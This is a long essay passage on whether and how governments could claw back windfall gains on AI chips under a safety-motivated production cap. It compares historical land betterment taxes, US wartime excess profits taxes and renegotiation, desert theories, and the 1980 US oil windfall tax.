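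Modern scholars of land taxation mostly side with Mill on how far such taxes should go. Lichfield and Connellan (2000) concluded that taking nearly all of the rent would amount to nationalising it and would virtually eliminate the market in land as an investment. George would have accepted that description but not seen it as an objection.

Most chip holders have a weaker claim to compensation than the buyer of the field. A firm that paid $30,000 for a chip before anyone expected a cap paid for what the chip would earn while factories kept making more, and paid nothing for the scarcity the cap later created. If the state takes the $21,000 that the cap added, the firm still has a chip worth what it would have been worth without the cap. Mill wanted to protect owners because they had paid for the gains they expected. This firm didn't expect the windfall, so Mill's reason gives it no claim to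 the money. Compensation is still open to dispute for later buyers, because they did pay for the scarcity.

The same problem arises for anyone who bought while governments were negotiating. Suppose a one-year-old chip would be worth $25,000 without a cap and $41,000 with one, and traders thought the two outcomes equally likely. The chip would sell for about $33,000. A baseline set at the market price just before the cap would already include $8,000 of windfall per chip, which every holder would keep. An earlier baseline would avoid that, but it would charge recent buyers for something they had already paid for. Mill gave a partial answer when he discussed people who bought land hoping its price would rise. Some of his contemporaries thought these buyers served the public by spotting good sites early. Mill replied that a public land department could do the same on everyone's behalf. Stockpiling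 chips ahead of a cap serves the public even less, since it puts more computing power into private hands just before a law meant to limit it.

### Whether the argument reaches a manufactured thing

George's principle seems to exclude chips. He attacked property in land because it "differs essentially from property in things of human production", and he wanted people to keep whatever labour had made. An AI chip is clearly a product of human labour. Engineers spend years designing it, and TSMC makes it in some of the most expensive factories ever built. On a strict reading of George, a firm that bought a chip from the people who made it owes nobody anything, however high the price goes.

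George also discussed monopolies other than land in Book VIII of *Progress and Poverty*. He reasoned that a monopoly's profit is already a kind of tax on production, so the state can take it without reducing production. But he exempted patents and copyrights because he saw them as rewards for the labour of inventors and writers. In 1888 he withdrew the exemption for patents because he now thought that a patent forbids other people to make a similar thing with their own labour, whereas a copyright protects only the particular work that someone made.

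A production cap, like a patent, forbids people to make a thing with their own labour, so the extra value it gives to existing chips looks much more like the profit from a patent than the reward for making a chip. George would still have had reservations about taxing that value, because he preferred abolishing business monopolies to taxing them and doubted that lawmakers could write a tax that fell only on the monopoly part of a firm's income. Governments that have capped chip production for safety cannot abolish the monopoly without giving up the cap. His doubt about the tax is another instance of the baseline problem.

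Mill's argument covers manufactured things more easily. He began his case in 1871 with goods that "cannot be prevented from being monopolized", and his first example was the railways, whose fares Parliament already limited. Railways are man-made, but what mattered to Mill was that competitors could not add to the supply, which would also be true of chips under a cap. The comparison is imperfect because a railway company could set its own prices, while chip owners compete for customers. They would all get the higher price, but none of them could have raised it alone.

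The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall's distinction between rent and quasi-rent helps separate the part of a chip's value that comes from making it from the part that comes from the cap. In his *Principles of Economics*, he imagines a shower of meteorites that are harder than diamonds and extremely useful to industry for cutting. If people pick them all up at once and no more can ever be found, their owners earn a true rent, like that of land. If more can be found, people search until the expected reward only just covers the trouble. The stones then earn high incomes for a while, but people search because they expect those incomes. Quasi-rent, the income that a produced asset earns above its running costs until supply catches up, belongs to this second case.

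Chips are normally like the stones that people can search for. High rents in 2026 led companies to order more chips and manufacturers to plan more factories. If a state taxed those rents away, it would get fewer chips the next time demand rose. While a cap lasts, it makes chips like the first kind of stone, whose supply is fixed. Each of the firm's chips is worth $36,000 under the cap. It would have fetched $15,000 anyway, including any quasi-rent from ordinary shortages, so the cap adds $21,000. But if a boom in AI would have raised the value of a three-year-old chip to $22,000 even without a cap, then $7,000 of the apparent windfall is quasi-rent, which the firm may keep for having bought chips before others did. The cap has then added only $14,000 per chip, and the firm's windfall falls from $21 million to $14 million.

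Landowners made a similar point about their own role. *The Origins of the British Fiscal Cadastre* (Grover and Grover, 2010) observes that large landlords often raised the capital for new districts, supplied the land and bore the losses if nobody came. An AI developer could say that its products are the reason anyone wants chips, and that a cap would not raise the price of something nobody wanted. This argument has some force, because the windfall comes from both the demand for computing and the law that stops supply from meeting it, and the holders may have helped create the demand. But without the cap, competition would have passed most of that benefit to customers as chip production caught up with demand. The developer's success does not entitle it to the part it can keep only because of the cap.

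The unearned-increment argument therefore applies to chips, but only to the part of their value that the cap adds. By that argument, up to $21 million of the value of the firm's chips could be taxed. Mill would have taken less than the full amount, to avoid taxing anything the firm had earned. Britain's first attempt at such a tax showed that his caution was sensible.

### The increment value duty of 1909

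David Lloyd George, the Liberal Chancellor of the Exchequer, proposed Britain's first tax on unearned increment in his budget of April 1909. He followed Mill closely, telling the Commons that the tax would not apply to gains owners had already made (Hansard, 1909). Valuers would determine the current price of all land, excluding buildings and improvements, and the state would take 20 percent of any later increase. He expected the tax to raise £50,000 in the first year and much more in time.

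The Act, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, set the duty at one pound for every complete five pounds of value added after 30 April 1909. The duty came due when the owner sold the land, granted a lease of more than 14 years or died. In place of the charge at death, companies were to pay every 15 years. This timing suited owners who had valuable land but little cash. According to Grover and Grover, Parliament also exempted farmland worth no more than its value for farming, as well as many modest owner-occupied homes, and let owners deduct 10 percent of the original value before calculating the tax.

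Lloyd George paired the duty with a second one that discouraged owners from overstating their land's value. An owner who overstated it in 1909 would pay less tax on later increases, but if the land stood undeveloped, he would also pay an annual duty of about 0.2 percent on the higher figure. A similar pairing might help with chips. Each holder could declare what its chips would be worth without the cap and pay a small yearly tax on that value. The rates would need changing, since the yearly tax on a chip would have only a few years to add up. To offset a 20 percent windfall tax over three years, the yearly tax would have to be nearly 7 percent. Even that rate would only remove the reason to exaggerate, without giving holders a reason to be accurate.

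The House of Lords, full of landowners, rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. The Liberals fought an election over it, lost their majority, but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support and passed the budget in 1910. The Lords then lost their power to block financial bills. The dispute was over land taxes that Lloyd George expected to raise half a million pounds, out of more than £14 million in new taxation. Douglas explains that the main purpose of the land taxes was to get a national land valuation past the Lords inside a finance bill, so that a general tax on land values could follow.

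The valuation went badly. Sir Edgar Harper, once the chief valuer, later blamed forms that had far too many questions for landowners. Austen Chamberlain, by then the Chancellor, told the Commons that judges had made some owners pay in circumstances Parliament had never intended, and had ruled in other cases that officials could not make a valuation (Hansard, 1919). He also blamed the attempt to value a whole country and tax it at the same time.

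By March 1913 the increment value duty had raised £23,254, less than half of what Lloyd George had forecast for its first year alone. The valuation had cost £1,393,000, or, on the face of it, about £60 for every £1 collected. These figures, from Hansard (1913), are the best evidence for the second standard objection to taxing unearned gains, that measuring them uses up the revenue.

The comparison is too harsh, though. The cost covered valuing nearly all the land in the country and collecting three other duties, and the four duties together had raised £1,458,000. Land values had also had little time to rise since 1909, and most owners had neither sold nor died. But the duty's yield hardly improved the following year, when it brought in £31,000 (Hansard, 1914). The Land Valuation Office still cost about £315,000 in 1916–17, during the war (Hansard, *Land Valuation*, 1917).

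The more useful comparison is with the duty on mineral rights, which had brought in 85 percent of the revenue by 1913. It taxed what landowners received for letting others mine their land, so officials could work from actual payments. Chamberlain kept this duty when he announced the repeal of the others in 1920. In Hansard (1920) he describes it as a simple tax with no practical difficulties, and the others as "unworkable". The government gave up the arrears on the repealed duties and refunded what owners had paid. According to Hansard (1923), it had repaid £913,706 by March 1923, out of total receipts of almost £6.8 million that included the mineral duties.

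Valuing chips would be far cheaper than valuing land. Every field is different, and in 1913 the Valuation Office employed 4,151 people to value land. Frontier AI chips come in a few dozen models at most, and two H100s of the same age are much the same. A regulator could publish a single table of no-cap values by model and year, though an error in it would affect every owner of that model. To limit the damage, a state could borrow from the mineral duty and tax the rent that chips actually earn above a published level, rather than their estimated sale value, which depends on guesses about future years. Firms that use their own chips receive no rent, so officials would still have to estimate one for them.

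A poorly designed tax can also fall on gains that people have earned. Works in Progress' *The failure of the land value tax* argues that bad drafting turned the 1910 taxes into a tax on builders' profits and caused a crash in the building industry. The claim about profits fits Chamberlain's complaint about duties that Parliament had never intended. The claim about the crash is harder to accept in full, because British housebuilding had been declining for several years before the tax began. For chips, the equivalent mistake would be to tax a cloud company on the whole price of its service, including software, cooling and staff. Customers pay one bill for all of it, just as the buyer of a new house pays one price for the building and the land.

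### The Uthwatt report and value that moves

Lichfield and Connellan (1997) divide the British history into two strands. One was raising revenue from land values, mostly for local government. The other was recovering "betterment", the value that the community's planning and building add to private land. Recovering betterment became urgent in the Second World War, when bombing had destroyed parts of many cities and the government expected to rebuild them. It appointed a committee under a judge, Augustus Uthwatt, to work out what the public should pay for land it needed and what it should recover from owners who gained.

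The Uthwatt Committee had to deal with speculation straight away, so its interim report advised that the state should pay no more for land than its value on 31 March 1939, five months before the war. Hansard's *Uthwatt Committee Interim Report* records that the government accepted this. Owners could not then profit from prices that rose because everyone knew the state would have to buy. Chip regulators could likewise set their baseline from prices on a date before serious negotiations began, then adjust it for age and for changes in demand. Without that adjustment, a chip price even two years old would be badly out of date, whereas an unadjusted 1939 price was tolerable for land.

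The final report followed in 1942. It defined betterment as a rise in land values caused by government action, either building something useful, such as a road, or restricting the use of someone else's land. The committee also found that planning controls mostly shift land value from one place to another rather than destroy it.

For example, a growing town might need only one of two nearby fields for housing. Each is worth £1,000 for farming and £10,000 for building. Since either is equally likely to be chosen, each sells for £5,500. The council then forbids building on the first field to preserve a view. That field falls to £1,000, and the second rises to £10,000 because the houses must now go there. The second owner gains £4,500, exactly what the first loses.

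The second owner is in almost the same position as a chip holder under a cap. Mill and George wrote about value that grew slowly with population and trade, and that no one had decided to create. The Uthwatt committee addressed gains that one owner receives because the state has forbidden another to do something. The committee's argument supports a claim on chip holders better than either older argument, because it doesn't depend on a theory about who owns the earth and it applies to manufactured goods as well as land.

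It also helps show whom the holders would owe. If the council has moved £4,500 from one field's owner to another's, the first owner has a stronger claim to the money than the public at large. Chipmakers that a cap stops from using their factories' full capacity would be in a similar position. But less of the value would move directly from one owner to another than it does with land. Owners of existing chips already rent out most of what they have, so they could not take over the manufacturers' lost business and would instead charge more. Most of the windfall would therefore come from customers, whose claim looks at least as good as the chipmakers'.

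The committee proposed recovering betterment in towns by valuing every site every five years and taking 75 percent of any increase in its annual value. In the countryside, the state would buy the right to develop all undeveloped land and pay the owners at once. The Spectator (1942) predicted that reformers would grow impatient, because five years would have to pass before there were two valuations to compare. A five-year wait would be useless for chips, because most of their working life would be over before the first levy was due.

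### Three more taxes, 1947 to 1985

The Labour government elected in 1945 went further than the committee. Under its Town and Country Planning Act of 1947, owners kept their land but lost the right to develop it without permission. Anyone who got permission had to pay a development charge equal to the full difference between the land's value in its existing use and its value with permission. *Betterment Levy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of land reform, reports that owners could claim on a £300 million fund for development value the Act had taken from them.

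The fund is the most serious British answer to the objection about unearned losses. The state paid landowners for losses that its own planning law had caused and charged them for gains that came from its own permissions, whereas Mill's option would have protected them from any fall in the market. The same rule would work for chips. A holder could set losses from the treaty's other provisions, such as a ban on large training runs, against its windfall from the cap. It could not ask for compensation after a slump like the one in November 2026, and the state could not claim the gains from that year's earlier boom, because the cap would not have caused either.

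The 1947 development charge also had a better baseline than the 1909 duty. The duty compared the value of land at two dates, while the charge compared its value on a single date with and without planning permission. Measuring a windfall from a production cap would take the same kind of comparison, between the value of chips with the cap and without it. Land valuers could look at nearby fields that had no permission, but if a cap covered the whole world, there would be no chips outside it to compare.

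The charge failed mainly because of its rate. An owner who sold a field for housing was supposed to receive only its value as a field, so owners had little reason to sell, and even less if they thought the next government might abolish the charge. Many held back their land. ALTER, a group that campaigns for land taxation, says the charge stopped the development it was meant to tax. The Conservatives won the 1951 election and ended the charge in November 1952, after little more than four years.

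Labour tried again in 1967 with a betterment levy. The initial rate was 40 percent of development value, which left owners a good reason to sell. A new Land Commission could also buy land and lease or resell it. The Conservatives returned to power in 1970 and abolished the levy that July, arguing that it had kept land off the market and pushed up prices. When an MP later asked how much revenue the country had lost through the abolition, a minister replied that finding out would cost too much (Hansard, 1974). He added that income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax had covered development gains since the levy ended.

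The last attempt began with support from both parties. *Development Land Tax*, a journal article on how the tax measured value, calls the earlier history "a saga of failure for political, administrative and technical reasons". It traces the new tax to December 1973, when a Conservative Chancellor announced a special charge on development gains during a property boom. Labour adopted the idea and passed the Development Land Tax Act in 1976. The main rate was 80 percent until the Conservatives cut it to 60 percent in 1979. Owners could measure their gain from the price they had paid or from the land's value in its current use, whichever suited them better. Drysdale, who advised clients on the tax as an accountant, recalls its sudden abolition in 1985 in *How to capture land value uplifts*. The government considered the tax too complicated for the revenue it raised.

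The firm with 1,000 chips would owe very different amounts under the four sets of rules. In the table, the cap begins when the chips are a year old and worth $25,000 each, and the firm pays two years later, when they are worth $36,000 each. The table includes the 10 percent deduction of 1909 but leaves out most other statutory allowances.

| Tax | In force | Rate | Baseline per chip | Firm pays |
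|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increment value duty | 1910–1920 | 20% | $25,000, the value when the cap began, plus 10% | $1.7 million |
| Development charge | 1948–1952 | 100% | $15,000, the value without the cap | $21 million |
| Betterment levy | 1967–1970 | 40% | $15,000, the value without the cap | $8.4 million |
| Development land tax | 1976–1985 | 80% at first | $30,000, the purchase price | $4.8 million |

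The baseline matters as much as the rate. The 1976 tax had twice the rate of the 1967 levy but would collect little more than half as much from this firm, because the firm could measure its gain from what it had paid. A government could therefore look severe while charging very little by setting a high rate and a generous baseline.

None of the four taxes lasted long after political fortunes changed, and landowners learned to wait. Chip owners would lose more by waiting. A field left empty from July 1948 to November 1952 was still as good as before, but a chip left idle that long would have used up nearly three-quarters of a six-year life. If the charge fell due only on sale, owners could still avoid it by running their chips and never selling them, and startups that needed second-hand chips would find very few on the market. A yearly charge on chips in use would avoid this problem, and owners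 who hoped for repeal would have to keep paying until it came.

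## War profits and whether owners deserve gains from an emergency

Mill and George argued over who had created the rise in land values, while the world wars raised the question of whether companies deserved profits that came to them because of an emergency. In the Second World War, the United States recovered such profits by taxing companies' "excess" profits and reopening the contracts of firms that supplied the armed forces. In philosophy, desert is what someone ought to receive because of something about them, such as the work they have done. A factory owner who earned three times as much without working harder had a weak claim of this kind to the extra money, and a chip holder under a cap might have no better claim to a windfall.

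### Two measures of excess

Denmark and Sweden began taxing war profits in 1915, and Britain soon followed with a rate that started at 50 percent and reached 80 percent in 1917 (Magalhães and De Lillo, *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, 2023). The US Congress passed its Second World War excess profits tax in October 1940, more than a year before the country joined the fighting. The Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Amendments of 1941* gives two reasons for the tax: Congress needed money for defence, and it did not want rearmament to create "new war millionaires" or make wealthy people much wealthier.

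The top rate of the excess profits tax was 50 percent at first, rose to 90 percent in 1942 and ended at 95 percent. The government promised to return a tenth of the tax after the war, so the Tax Foundation puts the final net rate at 85.5 percent. Congress also limited the combined burden of this tax and the ordinary corporate income tax to slightly more than 72 percent of income, according to *Excess Profits Tax Act, 1950*, which describes the successor tax of the Korean War. The wartime tax raised $164 million in fiscal year 1941 and $1.6 billion in 1942. *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42*, which the economist Shoup wrote in 1943, cited official estimates of $5.7 billion for 1943 and $10.3 billion for 1944. Congress repealed the tax in 1945.

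A company paid the tax only on profits above a protected amount, which it could calculate in either of two ways:

protected profit = 95% × average yearly profit in 1936–39

protected profit = 5% to 8% × invested capital

Invested capital meant roughly the money shareholders had put into the company or left in it, plus half of its formal borrowing. Under the 1942 law, the rate was 8 percent on the first $5 million and fell in steps to 5 percent on anything over $200 million. Companies chose whichever method gave the smaller tax bill, and roughly the first 37,000 taxable returns for 1941 split almost evenly between the two methods.

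The average-earnings method did not tax a company that had been making monopoly profits before the war, as long as it made no more during it. Shoup concluded that Congress meant to tax only profits due to the war. A clawback on chips would have the same aim. The invested-capital method taxes profits above a normal return, whatever their source. Used alone, it would tax an inventive firm with little capital more heavily than an uninventive firm with a lot. William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, complained in 1918 that this kind of tax deprived "industry, foresight and sagacity of their fruits". The 1942 law mostly avoided that problem by letting the inventive firm use its pre-war earnings as the baseline.

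### Firms that were already growing

Pre-war earnings are a poor baseline for a company that was growing. The two invented firms below had the same average profit in 1936–39 and the same profit in 1942, but the growing firm would have earned all of its 1942 profit without a war.

| $ million | Steady firm | Growing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profits in 1936, 1937, 1938 and 1939 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 9 |
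| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Profit in 1942 | 12 | 12 |
| Profit in 1942 without the war | 4 | 12 |
| Gain from the war | 8 | 0 |
| Tax at 90%, simple average | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Tax at 90%, growth option | 7.4 | 3.1 |

Congress created the growth option for this reason. A company could take its average profit for the last two years and add half the difference between that and its average for the first two, up to the profit of its best year. For the growing firm, this gives $6.5 million + $2.5 million = $9 million, and the law exempted 95 percent of that from the tax. The option cuts the firm's tax by more than half, but the firm still pays $3.1 million even though it gained nothing from the war. More than half the companies that used the average-earnings method for 1941 chose this option.

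The growth option would do much less for an AI company whose profits double every year. If the company earned $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million in the four years before a cap, it could expect to earn $32 million two years later even without the cap. The growth option would protect only $7.6 million of that. The 1942 law also protected an 8 percent return on capital added after 1939, but the average-earnings method excluded borrowed money from that capital, so a firm that had bought its newest chips with loans would get no such protection for them.

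Congress went further and let some companies claim what they would have earned in a normal pre-war period. One official example was a distiller founded in 1935 that had little to sell for most of the base period because its whisky was still ageing. Another was a mining company that started a new mine in 1939 and finished it in November 1941, which officials could treat as if it had been part of the business in 1939. An AI developer that was still training its first model when a cap began, or a cloud company with a half-built data centre, could make the same argument. Shoup doubted that officials had any standard for constructing such hypothetical histories. If they assumed that a firm had opened its mine earlier, they would also have to decide whether to assume that its competitors had responded.

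For a firm that buys chips once and keeps them, a baseline of average past earnings makes the opposite error and understates the gain from the cap. Suppose the 1,000 chips in the earlier example earned $13 million, $10 million and $7 million, after running costs, in the three years before the cap. Without the cap, they would have earned $5 million a year for three more years, but with it they earn $12 million a year. The cap adds $7 million a year, or $21 million in total, ignoring interest. But the excess over the pre-cap average of $10 million is only $2 million a year. Setting a baseline for each chip by model and age avoids both errors, because it doesn't depend on how many chips the firm had before.

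### Reopening contracts that firms had already signed

Military purchasing in early 1942 was so hurried that nobody could estimate what many goods would cost to make. The War and Navy Departments spent $22.9 billion in the year to June 1942, considerably more than all the country's military spending from 1789 to the end of the First World War. The Renegotiation Act of April 1942 let officials review a supplier's actual costs afterwards and order it to return "excessive profits". The Act did not define the term, and an amendment that October defined it as whatever amount was found to be excessive through renegotiation. In 1944 Congress listed factors that officials had to consider, including the firm's efficiency, the risks it had taken and its contribution to the war effort, especially through invention. That list tied renegotiation much more closely to what firms deserved than the tax did,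 since the tax treated efficient and wasteful firms alike.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Lichter v. United States* (1948). Jacob and Jennie Lichter ran a construction business in Cincinnati. In 1942 they signed nine subcontracts worth a total of $710,244, four of them before the Act passed. They said they had won the work through competitive bidding and that none of the contracts provided for renegotiation. The Under Secretary of War decided that $70,000 of their profit was excessive. After a tax credit of $42,981, they owed $27,019.

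The Court decided two other cases at the same time, in which a Los Angeles maker of precision parts owed $113,709 and a Massachusetts wool-combing company owed $15,883. The wool company had no government contracts and did not know where some of its wool would end up. Across the three cases, officials found about $766,000 of excessive profit, but tax credits covered 80 percent of it.

Justice Burton's opinion began with Congress's power to raise and support armies. He reasoned that if Congress could force men to fight, it could surely limit the profits of the people who supplied them. Congress could have taken over the factories, as it did to make the atomic bomb, but chose a milder method. Burton held that recovering the profits was not a taking, so the government owed no just compensation. He considered the recovery closer to a price ceiling or an excess profits tax. The Act could reach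 contracts signed before it passed, as long as the final payment was still due at that time. The Court did not decide whether the Lichters' profits were excessive, because they had missed their chance to contest the amount in the Tax Court. Justice Jackson dissented in their case and in the wool company's.

*Lichter* would help a government far less with chips. The decision depends on the war powers, and Burton also stressed that the government was the final buyer of everything the contractors made, whereas most computing customers are private. A government fighting a war could probably use *Lichter* to recover excessive profits on its own computing contracts, but retroactive charges in peacetime need other legal authority. Burton did cite a 1924 decision that let the government recover excess earnings from railways in peacetime, but railways were public utilities whose fares the government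 already regulated.

### What could make a windfall deserved

Joel Feinberg argued in "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) that people can deserve something only because of a fact about themselves. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a student deserves a high grade for having written a good paper. Feinberg added that sparing the student's mother from heartbreak might be another reason to give the grade, but it would not make the student deserve it. By this test, a chip owner can deserve its windfall only because of something it did or some quality it has, and not because governments agreed on a cap.

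Effort is the most obvious reason an owner might deserve the gain. The firm with 1,000 chips found a building, arranged the power and kept the machines running. But it would have done the same work without the cap, so its effort did not create the $21,000 that the cap added to each chip. The exception is work the firm does because of the cap, such as repairing old chips it would otherwise have scrapped. The cost of those repairs, plus a reasonable return, should be deducted from the windfall.

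Owners might object that effort and luck usually come together. *Taxing Option Luck* (Nam 2021) makes this point about Olympic champions, who need good genes and good fortune as well as training. But champions would not win without the training, whereas an H100 owner's gain per chip under a cap does not depend on effort.

Some owners have a better argument for keeping their gains because they saw them coming. A firm that bought chips early because it expected a boom keeps the profit from that boom anyway, since it would have made that profit without the cap. A firm that predicted the cap also showed skill, like merchants who store grain before a bad harvest. But the merchants help people by saving food for a shortage, while stockpiling chips works against the purpose of the cap.

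The third candidate is contribution, which gives the holder the strongest case. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), the political philosopher David Miller argued that people deserve economic rewards in proportion to the value of what they provide to others. Under a cap, customers value an hour on an old chip more than before because they have fewer alternatives. If a hospital uses its chips to find tumours that nobody else has the computing power to look for, its contribution has grown.

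Under a production cap, the chip owners' contribution becomes more valuable because the law stops other people from contributing. Suppose a town with ten doctors bars nine of them from practising. The tenth doctor's work is now worth much more, but unless she sees more patients, she has done nothing more to deserve her higher fees. Serena Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) argues that people deserve unequal rewards only if they had a fair opportunity to earn them. A company that wants to supply computing under a cap but cannot buy chips has lost that opportunity.

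A developer can still deserve the profit from using its chips well. If it earns $50 million a year from a medical product that runs on chips with a market rent of $12 million, the other $38 million comes from its software, staff, ideas and any other advantages the product has. The argument that owners don't deserve windfalls applies only to the $7 million of that rent that the cap added.

### Firms that helped make the cap necessary

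Some chip owners might seem to deserve a loss rather than a gain. If governments cap chip production because a few developers were racing to build dangerous systems, those developers will own many of the chips that rise in value. The Natural Resources Defense Council objected to CFC makers' windfalls on similar grounds.

Responsibility for an AI race is hard to divide. No single company's purchases would have made the cap necessary, all the purchases were legal, and each company could say it was keeping up with the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether desert always requires responsibility, but it seems to be required when the claim is that someone deserves to lose money. A regulator would therefore need to show that a developer knew of the danger and could reasonably have held back, and should be more lenient with a cloud company that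 only rented chips to developers.

Even then, the argument would change little about the windfall. If a company does nothing to deserve $21 million, it already has no claim to the money, whatever its share in causing the danger. That share could only justify charging the company more than $21 million, which would be a punishment. In *Lichter* the Court said that recovering excessive profits was not a penalty. A charge that rose with a company's guilt would be harder to describe that way, and the company could fairly demand a hearing about what it had done wrong. The argument works better as a reply to developers who cite their contribution to useful AI, because they would have to count their contribution to the danger as well.

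### Nozick's reply

The philosopher Robert Nozick would have said that none of this shows the firm owes anyone anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he held that people are entitled to what they acquire without wronging anyone, whether or not they deserve it. Nobody deserves to be born with two healthy kidneys, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to one of them. Nozick wrote of people's natural talents that "they are entitled to them, and to what flows from them". The firm has taken nothing from anyone, since it bought its chips from a willing seller and its customers agree to pay the new rent.

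Even if owners don't deserve a gain, that also doesn't show who should have the money instead. Neither customers, who would get cheap computing, nor the Treasury, which would get $21 million, have done anything to deserve it. Almost everything people own depends partly on luck, including where they were born and when they bought a house, so a state that could take whatever its owner did not deserve could take almost anything.

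One response is that entitlement depends on rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "entitlement" for claims that arise from social or legal institutions, whereas desert can exist without them. If the law that creates the cap also contains a clawback, the firm was never entitled to the windfall under those rules. Nozick would have answered that people have rights that limit which rules a state may make. The disagreement is then about those rights, and deciding whether the firm deserves the windfall would not settle it.

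Anyone who thinks that chip holders owe something therefore needs another premise. Nozick himself supplied one when he argued that a state may ban risky activities, but that the people who gain safety from the ban must compensate those it disadvantages. Under a cap, this principle could entitle chip manufacturers and would-be buyers to payment. But everyone the cap protected would owe that payment, so a chip holder would owe no more than an equally safe person who owned none.

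The comparison with soldiers in *Lichter* suggests a premise that does single out holders. Burton wrote that in total war civilians must sacrifice property and profits "with at least the same fortitude" as drafted soldiers show in risking their lives. The underlying principle is that when a state burdens some people to deal with a common danger, others should not grow rich from the same measures. A chip cap would impose far smaller burdens than a war does, but it would still reduce manufacturers' sales and make customers pay more, while holders gained from the same rule. This seems a plausible reason for holders to share their gain, and it doesn't depend on judging their character. It would be weaker if the cap burdened others very little.

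American law makes the government pay when it takes property. In *Givings*, Bell and Parchomovsky (2001) argue more generally that the government should often charge when it gives property or makes property more valuable. One of their examples is a 1928 Supreme Court case in which a state had ordered a man's cedar trees destroyed to protect nearby apple orchards from a fungus. In their view, the state should have compensated him and charged the apple growers.

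A government can't charge for every benefit it creates. A new park, for example, raises the price of every house around it. Bell and Parchomovsky therefore consider whether the state can identify who gained, how closely the gain is connected to a loss the state imposed on someone else, and whether the recipient could have refused the benefit. The first two tests support charging chip holders, because most of them are known and they gain from a restriction on manufacturers. The third counts against charging them, because a firm that uses its own chips cannot refuse the rise in their value, although one that rents them out could keep its old prices.

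If neither side has the better claim, they could split the money. *Of Equal Wrongs and Half Rights* (Parchomovsky, Siegelman and Thel, 2007) recommends equal division in a limited set of private disputes over gains that nobody could sensibly have worked or planned for. That might suit an owner and a tenant whose lease doesn't say who benefits if a cap doubles the value of the chips. Equal division is harder to apply between owners and the public, because the public has no claim unless one of the earlier premises holds.

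### Taxing luck without discouraging work

Even if holders owe nothing, a state might tax their gains because it needs revenue and the tax would do little harm. Kades (1999), in *Windfalls*, defines a windfall as a gain that does not come from work, planning or any other productive activity that society wants to reward. One of his examples is a golden meteor that lands on a farmer's field. Taxing the meteor will not reduce the number of meteors, whereas taxing the farmer's wheat may lead him to grow less. Kades also cites the rent controls in Washington during the First World War, which stopped landlords from profiting fully when war workers crowded into the city. Those landlords resemble chip holders quite closely, because they owned something that people suddenly needed and could not quickly get elsewhere.

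Some evidence suggests that wartime taxes did little damage. Magalhães and De Lillo cite a 1954 survey in which the overwhelming majority of businesses said the Korean War's excess profits tax had not affected how much they invested in new plant and equipment. The survey relied on the businesses' own reports, however, and they knew the tax was temporary. Companies today may also find it easier to move investments abroad.

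High taxes on profits can also discourage careful spending. At a rate of 90 percent, a company that wastes $1 million loses only $100,000 of its own money. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman warned in 1943 that higher corporate taxes were likely to encourage higher costs, and gave this as one reason for keeping renegotiation. The problem arises because the tax falls on the whole profit, including gains from good management as well as luck. Under a fixed yearly charge on each chip, a firm that cut its electricity bill by $1 million would keep the full saving, less ordinary tax.

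Kades's argument also covers only gains that investors did not count on. A firm that bought chips in 2026 without thinking about a cap would have bought just as many if it had known that the state would take the windfall. But some investors count on rare, very large gains to make up for many losses, and they would invest less if they expected the state to take those gains.

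## The US oil windfall tax of 1980 and the reward for risk

Oil companies are investors of this kind, because they drill many dry wells and need the few that strike oil to pay for the rest. The US Congress still taxed their windfalls in 1980. The law took most of the gain on oil that large companies had already found, but left them good reason to look for more. Chip owners could object to a clawback on the same ground as oil companies, that they risked losing their money and so should keep an unexpected gain.

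### How Congress taxed old and new oil

From 1971 the federal government limited the price of most American oil. By 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, producers could charge $5.86 a barrel for oil from properties that had started producing before 1973 and $13.06 for most newer oil. Oil free of controls sold for about $18.50. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would phase out the controls by the end of September 1981, to encourage energy conservation and exploration. Meanwhile, world prices were rising steeply after the revolution in Iran. Congress's tax staff estimated that decontrol would add more than $400 billion to the industry's profits between 1980 and 1990.

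A change in the law therefore created much of the windfall, as a production cap would for chips. Congress thought the gain on old oil was unearned because companies had drilled many of the wells expecting only the controlled price. Many observers doubted that Congress would have accepted decontrol without a windfall tax, and Carter signed one in April 1980.

Despite its name, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was not a tax on a company's profits. For each barrel, the producer owed

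tax = rate × (selling price − base price)

The base price was roughly what that type of oil had sold for under the controls, and it rose with inflation every quarter. European governments used a similar price threshold for some of their energy levies in 2022. In the American law, the rate and the base price both depended on the type of oil. These are the rates that applied just before the tax ended:

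| Type of oil | Rate for major companies | Rate for independents | Base price, 1980 | Base price, mid-1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most oil from fields producing before 1979 | 70% | 50% | $12.81 | $19.54 |
| Oil from very small wells and a naval reserve | 60% | 30% | $15.20 | $23.19 |
| Heavy oil, and extra oil forced out of old fields | 30% | 30% | $16.55 | $22.92 |
| Newly discovered oil | 22.5% | 22.5% | $16.55 | $22.92 |

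At the average world price in 1980 of $32.37 a barrel, a major company owed $13.69 on a barrel of old oil. It kept $18.68 before other taxes, which was still more than the controls would have let it charge. On a barrel of newly discovered oil, at the later rate of 22.5 percent, it would have owed $3.56 and kept $28.81.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983) quotes a House report that explains why the tax rates differed. Congress wanted high rates where a better price would bring little extra oil and low rates where it would bring more. A company could not go back and drill more wells in 1970, so taxing oil from the wells it had drilled then would reduce production little, but a high tax on oil from new wells could easily lead it not to drill next year.

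Independent producers had challenged the tax because it exempted some oil from northern Alaska, and the Constitution requires excise taxes to be uniform throughout the country. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax, finding that Congress had exempted that oil because drilling there was costly and difficult, rather than to favour Alaska.

### What the tiers would mean for chips

Chips that firms bought long before anyone discussed a cap resemble old oil. They already exist, so a tax on their windfall cannot reduce their number. Chips made under the cap differ from newly discovered oil because no reward could raise production above the quota. Their makers need only enough to cover their costs and a normal profit.

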